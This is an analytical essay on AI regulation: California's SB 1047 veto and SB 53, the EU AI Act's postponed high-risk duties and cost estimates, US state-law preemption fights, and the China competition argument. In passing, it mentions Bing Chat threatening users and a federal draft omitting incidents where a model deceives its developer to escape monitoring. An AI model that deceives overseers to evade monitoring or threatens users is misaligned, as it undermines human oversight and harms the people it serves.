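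She also wrote that firms would have to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that did not yet exist. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance, and NIST had published a draft in July. Wiener (2024) disputed both claims on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, but conceded that NIST had not finished its guidance. Gandhi, whose organisation Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the House members repeated the NIST claim to Newsom four days later.

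Lofgren's prediction that companies would incorporate elsewhere was also weak. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving would not have exempted them. A company could still have withheld a model from the state, and Lofgren had an example in Meta's recent decision not to release some of its AI in Europe.

Her concern about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, was better founded. The bill would have made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over modified copies unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A company that published a model would therefore have had to consider what strangers could turn it into for less than that, and the safest course would often have been not to publish. More evidence about catastrophic risk would not have removed this drawback of the bill.

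### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected two of the usual reasons for delay. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

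Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules should follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. His position combines a call for evidence with a call for a better bill. Taken literally, the objection about size is a reason to cover more models, which few of the bill's opponents wanted.

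Newsom's message and Lofgren's letter of 7 August both contain the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom's staff had probably read the House members' letters, but the overlap doesn't show that the letters changed his mind. He also had an economic reason for caution about regulation, and he opens his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

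On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Lofgren welcomed the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats and said that the federal government should handle the issue. She and Eshoo had praised parts of SB 1047, including its whistleblower protections and public reporting. MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, describes a campaign group's letter asking members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts they supported. Congress had not legislated on whistleblower protections or public reporting by the time California did so a year later.

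### Who gathers the evidence

In early 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to the call for evidence with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, and that refusing to regulate until there is more helps keep it skewed.

Part of the problem is that AI companies decide what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers also warn companies that an engineer's email about a danger can help the other side in court, which gives companies a reason not to write such things down. If nobody has to record dangers, a shortage of records is weak evidence that there are few dangers.

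Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but detecting subtler prejudice in how it describes people takes far more work. Harms that have never happened are harder still to measure. Engineers had taken some comfort from the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986.

Industry money may skew the evidence too. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had worked for or received funding from large technology companies. That doesn't make their findings wrong, and bias can also exaggerate risks, since people who study catastrophic risk often chose the subject because it frightens them. Casper and his co-authors focus on biases that would hide or understate risks.

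Most usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing information.

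They list 15 process goals, including registering models, assessing risks internally and externally, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and labelling AI-generated content. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

SB 1047 contained both substantive and process rules. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, and the argument that safety tests aren't ready is strongest against it. The published safety plans, audits and incident reports were process rules, and the need for more evidence is a poor reason to oppose them. Lofgren and Eshoo partly recognised this when they praised the reporting requirements, but they still asked legislators to reject the whole bill.

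Process rules have downsides. Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registering models practically negligible, which is probably true, but less so for the longer list. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the US government expects to spend billions of dollars over ten years collecting and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. The report's contributors still think the benefits are likely to be far greater.

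### Similar words and unlisted employers

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* includes a quiz in which readers identify which of three quotations, printed with the subject blacked out, come from the AI debate. The quotations are hard to tell apart. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from the House Democrats' letter to Newsom.

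The quiz shows that people can use the same argument against almost any rule, so it is worth asking what evidence would satisfy them. It doesn't show that the three speakers were equally wrong or had the same motives. The evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965, whereas nobody had established anything comparable about AI catastrophes in 2024, so the same claim could be false about tobacco and true about AI.

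Blacking out the subject also removes information. Lofgren's letter to Wiener uses nearly the same words as the quotation in the quiz, but only about restrictions on open-source models. She cites a report published the previous month by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised monitoring instead of such restrictions for the time being. Her claim is specific, and readers can check it against its source. Casper and his co-authors do warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

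Casper and his co-authors' complaint about conflicts of interest is better supported. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* has seventeen authors, and five of them had links to companies that AI rules might affect. The five were a vice president at Meta and founders of companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs, but the article listed only their academic posts. In October 2024 the article's website added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so Casper and his co-authors consider the conflicts still undisclosed. That is fair, because a legislator reading the article could not have told which authors had links to affected companies.

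It doesn't follow that the authors wanted to block regulation. Five of the seventeen later worked on California's expert report, which recommended new disclosure duties for the industry. They included Fei-Fei Li of World Labs and Percy Liang of Together.ai. The report's title page again lists both only under Stanford.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Li led Newsom's expert group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It argued that evidence should be defined broadly to include simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

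The group agreed with Casado that marginal risk should be central. But it treated the inconclusive evidence as a reason to set up ways of gathering more. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release. The group recommended whistleblower protections, outside assessments and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also noted that evidence of dangerous capabilities had grown since the veto.

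Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. His office said in *What They Are Saying* that the bill enacted the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
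| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
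| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most respects, and the legislature weakened it further before passing it. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give auditors time to build up their business, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law asks large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. Late amendments also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, as the committee's later analysis notes. SB 1047 would have required a report within three days if hackers stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under SB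 53, a theft of weights becomes reportable only once it has caused death or injury, which is a poor result for a process that began with a call for better evidence.

The new law improves on SB 1047 in some ways. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state can also fine a large company just for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047 would mainly have fined developers for violations that caused or threatened harm.

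Newsom's chief objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If anything, the objection had become stronger. His expert group pointed out that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, showed that developers needed less computing than before to reach a given level of performance. He may have cared less about the threshold than his veto message suggested. A better defence of signing SB 53 is that a crude threshold does less damage when it is used to determine who must publish documents than who may release a model. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

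The veto therefore delayed required safety plans and incident reports by about a year, from January 2025, when SB 1047 would have taken effect, to January 2026, when SB 53 did. California also did not get the duty of care, the audits or the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and it has no date for revisiting them. In return, it got a law that the governor would sign, based on a public review of the evidence. Newsom set no deadline when he called for evidence, but unlike the tobacco companies, he appointed people to look for it and acted within four months of their report.

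Nobody knows whether SB 1047 would have worked better than SB 53. Courts would have had to decide what "reasonable care" meant for a new technology, and some companies might have stopped publishing open models. It is also too early to say how much SB 53 reveals, because the state's Office of Emergency Services only has to start producing anonymised summaries of incident reports in January 2027.

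## The EU AI Act's postponed duties and the cost of rules

Opponents of SB 1047 mostly asked for more evidence. In Europe, where legislators had passed a general AI law in 2024, the companies that wanted to postpone parts of it argued mainly that the rules would cost too much. They got some of what they asked for. In July 2026, six days before the AI Act's largest set of duties was due to start, the EU moved the date to December 2027 for some AI systems and August 2028 for others.

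The duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are defined by what they are for, not by how much computing went into them. One group is stand-alone systems for listed uses. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other group is AI that acts as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must control the quality of its data, keep records, explain the system to its users, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that it can sometimes do itself.

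These duties mostly address discrimination, errors and physical safety, not the catastrophes that SB 1047 aimed to prevent. The Act covers the most capable models through separate duties on "general-purpose" models. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the EU has not postponed them.

### From refusal to postponement

According to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), the company letter of 3 July 2025 had 46 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. They wanted a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that a pause would show a commitment to "regulatory quality over speed" and reassure investors (Silicon Canals).

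The European Commission refused the next day. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying "there is no stop the clock". The refusal left room for a later delay, since Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was ruling out a general grace period "at this stage". Academics and campaign groups also wrote to the Commission that month to oppose any delay, in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

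In August, many member states missed the deadline to designate the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed theirs to deliver the technical standards for high-risk systems. On 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission cited the member states' slow progress and companies' need for time to adapt. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other guidance, and set a final date by which they would start regardless.

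Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the deal their negotiators reached in May 2026, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the final vote to 29 June. The table compares the proposal with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Before | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
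|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | When standards or guidance are ready, with a latest date | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | The same, with a longer transition | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
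| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | General duty on companies dropped | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Registering systems that qualify for an exemption from high-risk status | Required | Dropped | Required, with less information |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

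The legislators were stricter than the Commission on the last four of these six points. The new ban covers apps made for the purpose, and also any general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. The law also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, which now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The office can carry out inspections and impose fines. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 more staff for its new tasks.

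The postponement will have effects after 2028 because the duties don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without ever meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to start selling by July 2026 to get this exemption.

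### What the rules would cost

The best-known estimate comes from Mueller's 2021 *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which predicted that the draft Act would cost that much and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* calls a "high-profile US lobbyist".

Mueller took his numbers from a Commission-funded study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The researchers had estimated that the rules would add 17% to the cost of an AI system for a company that met none of them already. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the researchers expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting that mistake alone reduces his €31 billion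 to about €3 billion. Even that is too high, because most companies already do some of what the Act requires.

Mueller's other claim, that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, is better supported. It is roughly what CEPS had estimated for setting up a quality management system (up to €330,000) and running it for a year (€71,400). A quality management system is a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS agreed that these costs matter for small companies, but pointed out that a company that already had such a system would not pay to set one up, and that a new one would also serve its later products.

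The Commission's own estimate in 2021 was about €10,000 per company, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It left out the quality system because, as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports, Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading" when most companies making AI already had one. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer, but doubtful for a start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants. Both estimates can therefore have been made honestly, and they differ mainly because they describe different companies.

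The industry has since produced its own figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats Mueller's total and cites the German AI Association, which in 2025 put operating costs at €300,000 a year and certification at over €200,000. *Making digital regulation work* describes the association's study of the coming standards, which drew on interviews with 23 AI providers. They included Mistral, which also signed the letter asking for a pause. These companies know their own costs better than anyone, but they gain if the figures look high.

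Campaigners for stricter rules have also estimated the costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated that even the heaviest proposed duties on general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The estimate doesn't cover high-risk systems, but the companies also asked in their letter to pause the general-purpose duties, and cost looks like a weak reason to pause those.

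The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, acknowledges that there are no reliable calculations of what the Act costs companies, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Commission staff still estimated that the postponement would save €68 million to €204 million a year. They started from the 2021 estimate for all compliance and verification, €200 million to €600 million a year, and assumed that costs would be 34% higher if the duties began without standards.

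The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question, 20% expected their costs to rise by over 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. Using 80% for the first group and the middle of the range for the other two gives

0.20 × 80% + 0.133 × 65% + 0.267 × 35% ≈ 34%.

The other 40% of respondents gave no figure, so this calculation treats them as expecting no increase. Without them, the average would be 57% and the saving €113 million to €340 million. The sample is also small, since the survey had 44 responses and the percentages are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered this question.

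These sums are small compared with what Europe spends on AI. Mueller's figures imply AI spending of about €64 billion a year by 2025 (€10.9 billion divided by 17%), and the Commission's highest estimate for all compliance and verification is less than 1% of that. The cost could still be heavy for a small company without a quality system, but the amending law lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified one, which only companies with fewer than ten staff could do before. This reduces the largest item in the €400,000 without postponing any deadline.

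The Commission did not estimate how much the postponement could harm the people the duties were meant to protect. It wrote in its proposal that the changes should not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, but its staff acknowledged in an accompanying paper that the new timetable could delay the benefits. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that a biased model could deny somebody a loan without their knowledge. EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to such cases, but they don't require a lender to test the model for bias before using it.

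The Commission also had several policy options, including a shorter postponement, but skipped a full impact assessment on the grounds that there were none to compare. Parliament and the member states chose a different option from the Commission's when they fixed the dates. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates one-sided and warns that looser rules could strengthen the large foreign technology companies that already dominate the market.

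### Standards, overlapping laws and investment

The unfinished standards are the best reason for postponement. The Act describes its requirements in general terms, such as "accuracy" and "robustness", and the standards translate them into procedures that an engineer can follow. Companies don't have to use the standards, but the law presumes that those that do are complying. Without them, a small company would have to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough, and might have to pay for an outside assessment instead of doing its own.

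The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was final, and had to revise its request in 2025 to match the final text. According to a Council of the EU presentation, the new deadline was August 2026, the month the duties were due to start. In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would skip the formal vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that they adopted the standard on quality systems in July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, ten weeks after the duties were supposed to begin. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft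 that July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes.

Preparations for enforcement were no further along. Some products need approval from an independent assessment body, and a member state can't designate one until it has set up the authority that makes designations. A manufacturer could have met every requirement and still had nobody to certify its product.

These problems justify a postponement about as long as the one the EU chose for the listed uses. The nearly 14 months from October 2026 to December 2027 are a reasonable time to put a new standard into practice if the others follow soon. The problems don't justify postponing everything. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to keep records of its credit decisions or to assign a trained employee to check them, so the EU could have started some duties on time. It also imposed the ban on sexual deepfakes with about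 four months' notice and no harmonised standard, and asked providers only for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

The Commission's idea of starting the duties when the standards were ready fitted this argument more closely than fixed dates do. But company staff help to write the standards, so a start date that depended on the standards would have rewarded slow work. Fixed dates avoid this problem and tell companies when to be ready. They also make the delay easier to defend, because the duties start by default when the date arrives, although August 2026 was a fixed date too and was postponed. If the EU moves the dates again, companies that prepared on time will have been put at a disadvantage twice. During the Commission's consultation, consumer groups warned that a slowdown would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

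Overlapping laws are a real problem for manufacturers, because a machine that contains AI could have to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes a more sectoral approach to high-risk systems. The amending law does this for machinery by moving the AI requirements into the machinery rules. For other products, the Commission has until 1 August 2027, one day before the product duties would originally have started, to issue guidance on combining the two sets of checks. The extra year for products is therefore easy to defend. Overlap is a weaker reason to postpone the rules on hiring or exam software, which no product safety law covers. In a Commission survey of small and medium-sized companies, only 8% mentioned bureaucracy or duplication as a difficulty with the Act, while 30% were unsure what it covered.

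The argument about Europe's lag in AI is the weakest of the four. The signatories said unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment while the United States and China moved ahead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). But the high-risk duties had never applied, so they could have affected investment only through companies' expectations. Nobody has shown how large that effect was. In 2021, before the Act was law, Mueller reported that about 7% of non-financial businesses in Europe used AI. The Commission's staff put the share at 13.5% of companies with ten or more employees in 2025. The figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they don't suggest that the Act stopped businesses from adopting AI.

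Foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU have the same duties, so the rules don't favour them there, although a European start-up is more likely to depend on the EU market. More importantly, the lag gives no reason to choose December 2027 over any other date. Standards will eventually be finished and legislators can fix an overlap, but if the duties deter investors now, they will deter them just as much in 2027, so the lag is an argument for changing or repealing the rules.

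### How common the cost arguments are

Birhane and colleagues made the only count of how often these arguments appear in news about AI regulation. Besides the narratives, they recorded 249 instances of industry influence. Their totals combine two very different samples. One consists of Reuters articles from the run-up to the postponement, published around the negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The team searched Google News for these, kept only stories with relevant titles, and drew 75 from the 181 that remained. Researchers had shared the other 25 articles in a private discussion forum.

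| Narrative | 25 forum articles | 75 Reuters articles | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Any narrative | 52% | 48% | 49% |

Each of the four narratives is about two to three times as common in the forum articles as in the Reuters articles, so the Reuters column better reflects ordinary news coverage. But its data end in March 2025, before the companies wrote their letter. The labels are also uncertain, since the two annotators often disagreed before discussing them.

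Both governments and companies use these arguments. In eight of the twelve articles that mention competitiveness, the researchers also recorded a government adopting the industry's framing. But they treated words such as "simplification" and "regulatory burden" as signs of the red tape narrative. "Simplification" is in the amending law's official title, so an official who only wanted more time because the standards were late could be counted as using that narrative. The team's funders include the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society work on the AI Act, so the team is not neutral either.

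Birhane and colleagues say that their results can't show whether any of this affected the law. Nobody seems to have compared the drafts of the AI amendments with lobbyists' texts, as researchers did for the EU's tobacco directive. The Commission changed its position four and a half months after the companies' letter, but also after the member states and the standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so the timing fits either explanation. The companies asked for two years and got 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for products, with no pause for general-purpose models.

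Lobbying continued after the proposal. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, told Euronews that it welcomed the postponement but wanted "bolder" action, including a higher computing threshold for models that the Act treats as a "systemic risk". The threshold may well be out of date, but changing it is unrelated to the late standards that were the official reason for the law.

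## The US fight over state AI laws and the argument from China

The EU postponed duties already written into its law, but the United States has no general AI law to postpone. Most of its binding rules on AI come from the states, so people who want fewer rules have tried to stop the states from making them. They make two arguments that someone else should go first. One is that Congress should regulate AI instead of fifty state legislatures, and the other is that American rules of any kind help China.

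### From a ten-year ban to a federal bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states, for ten years, from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate there, and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates support for state AI laws, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

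President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national standard. According to the news site Biometric Update, these would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

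In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a revised version of part of it as the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal safety rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
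| Executive order, December 2025 | Any that the Justice Department can persuade a court to strike down | None, though officials had to draft a proposal for Congress |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits every six months |
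| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Duties on the same three subjects |

As of late November 2026, Congress has passed none of these bills, so no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. The executive order binds federal officials but not state legislatures. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act, but courts would not have to agree. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

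Federal pressure may still have had some effect in Colorado, whose 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit. Three weeks later, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), and EPIC complains that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements. But Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once, so the lawsuit probably sped up a rollback that many people in Colorado already wanted.

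Other states have kept their AI laws despite lawsuits. xAI failed to get a preliminary injunction against a California law that makes companies disclose what they train their models on, and it has appealed. It also failed to get one against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI based the Minnesota case on free speech, so it is little evidence of how courts would rule on preemption.

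### Is one federal rule better?

There are good reasons to prefer a national rule. Companies can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so a strict law in one large state can become the standard for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. Companies also have to pay lawyers to follow every state's laws, which is hardest for small firms.

The cost of differences between state laws depends on the subject they regulate. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 all cover frontier models and are similar, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require published safety plans and incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents in California and 72 hours in the other two states, so reporting within 72 hours would meet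 all three deadlines. The Illinois bill also requires outside audits. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, complying with a second or third law of this kind probably adds little cost.

State laws on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes vary much more, and they affect many more companies. A company can't always comply with all of them by following the strictest state's law, because two states may have incompatible requirements. But the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate companies that use AI and to protect children. It would therefore impose uniformity where state laws are already similar, and leave most of the differences in place.

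The better reason for a federal frontier law is that the effects cross state lines. If a model developed in California helped someone attack a power grid, the victims could be anywhere. People in states with no AI law also benefit from California's safety reports, which anyone can read. This supports a strong federal rule, but not a ban on state laws with nothing in their place. The legal version of the argument is also shaky. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confine sows too tightly, although most of those farms are in other states. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, it did not mention interstate effects in its complaint, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The official who announced the move objected to "woke DEI ideology" (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

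A fair test of people who say "leave it to Congress" is whether they have proposed something for Congress to pass. The backers of the 2025 ban said it would give Congress time to write a national law, but they did not include one in their bill. The ban would have lasted ten years, a very long time in AI, and nothing in the clause obliged Congress to pass a law in that time. Obernolte did better a year later. His draft with Trahan would have let states regulate again after three years, and it was stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. It required independent audits, and developers would have had to report critical incidents even if nobody had been harmed, which would close SB 53's gap on stolen model weights. It was weaker in other ways, because it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or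 less from duties that the states apply to them.

Critics still disliked the draft. One objection in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* was that state laws set a floor that other states can build on, while the federal bill would set a ceiling. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad, but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing it, according to a release on the site Capitol Releases.

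In July, Trahan said that the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard" (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, she called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would answer the critics but give up the single standard, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. The companies' responses will also show what they want, because those that mainly want a federal safety rule can still support the bill, while those that mainly want the state laws gone have much less reason to.

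### Election money

Companies and investors have spent money to promote the argument for one federal rule. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm a16z launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. It also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead.

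Supporters of stricter rules also have money, though less of it. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, run Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the group's political arm. Anthropic sells frontier models and might gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, so its interest needs as much scrutiny as Meta's.

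Leading the Future says it wants a national framework, but the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Great American AI Act later took much the same approach as that law. Opposing Bores is consistent with wanting one national rule, but also with wanting no rule of this kind.

Nobody has yet shown what effect the money had on the 2026 elections. The Democrats won the House for many reasons, and a super PAC that backs candidates who would have won anyway will look more effective than it is.

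### The argument from China, step by step

The argument that American rules help China is a free-rider argument, like the one that opponents of the Kyoto Protocol used. It runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give whichever country leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough to overtake the United States.
3. The named measure would slow American developers.
4. China would not adopt a similar measure.
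5. So the measure would hand China the lead, and the danger would remain, because Chinese developers would build the same systems anyway.

The conclusion depends on every other step. If China were far behind, the United States could slow down a little and stay ahead. If the measure barely slowed anyone, it wouldn't matter how close China was, and if China adopted a similar measure, neither country would lose ground.

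Chinese AI systems are close behind American ones. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which examines the premises of this argument, reports that the performance gap between them shrank from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to early 2025. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

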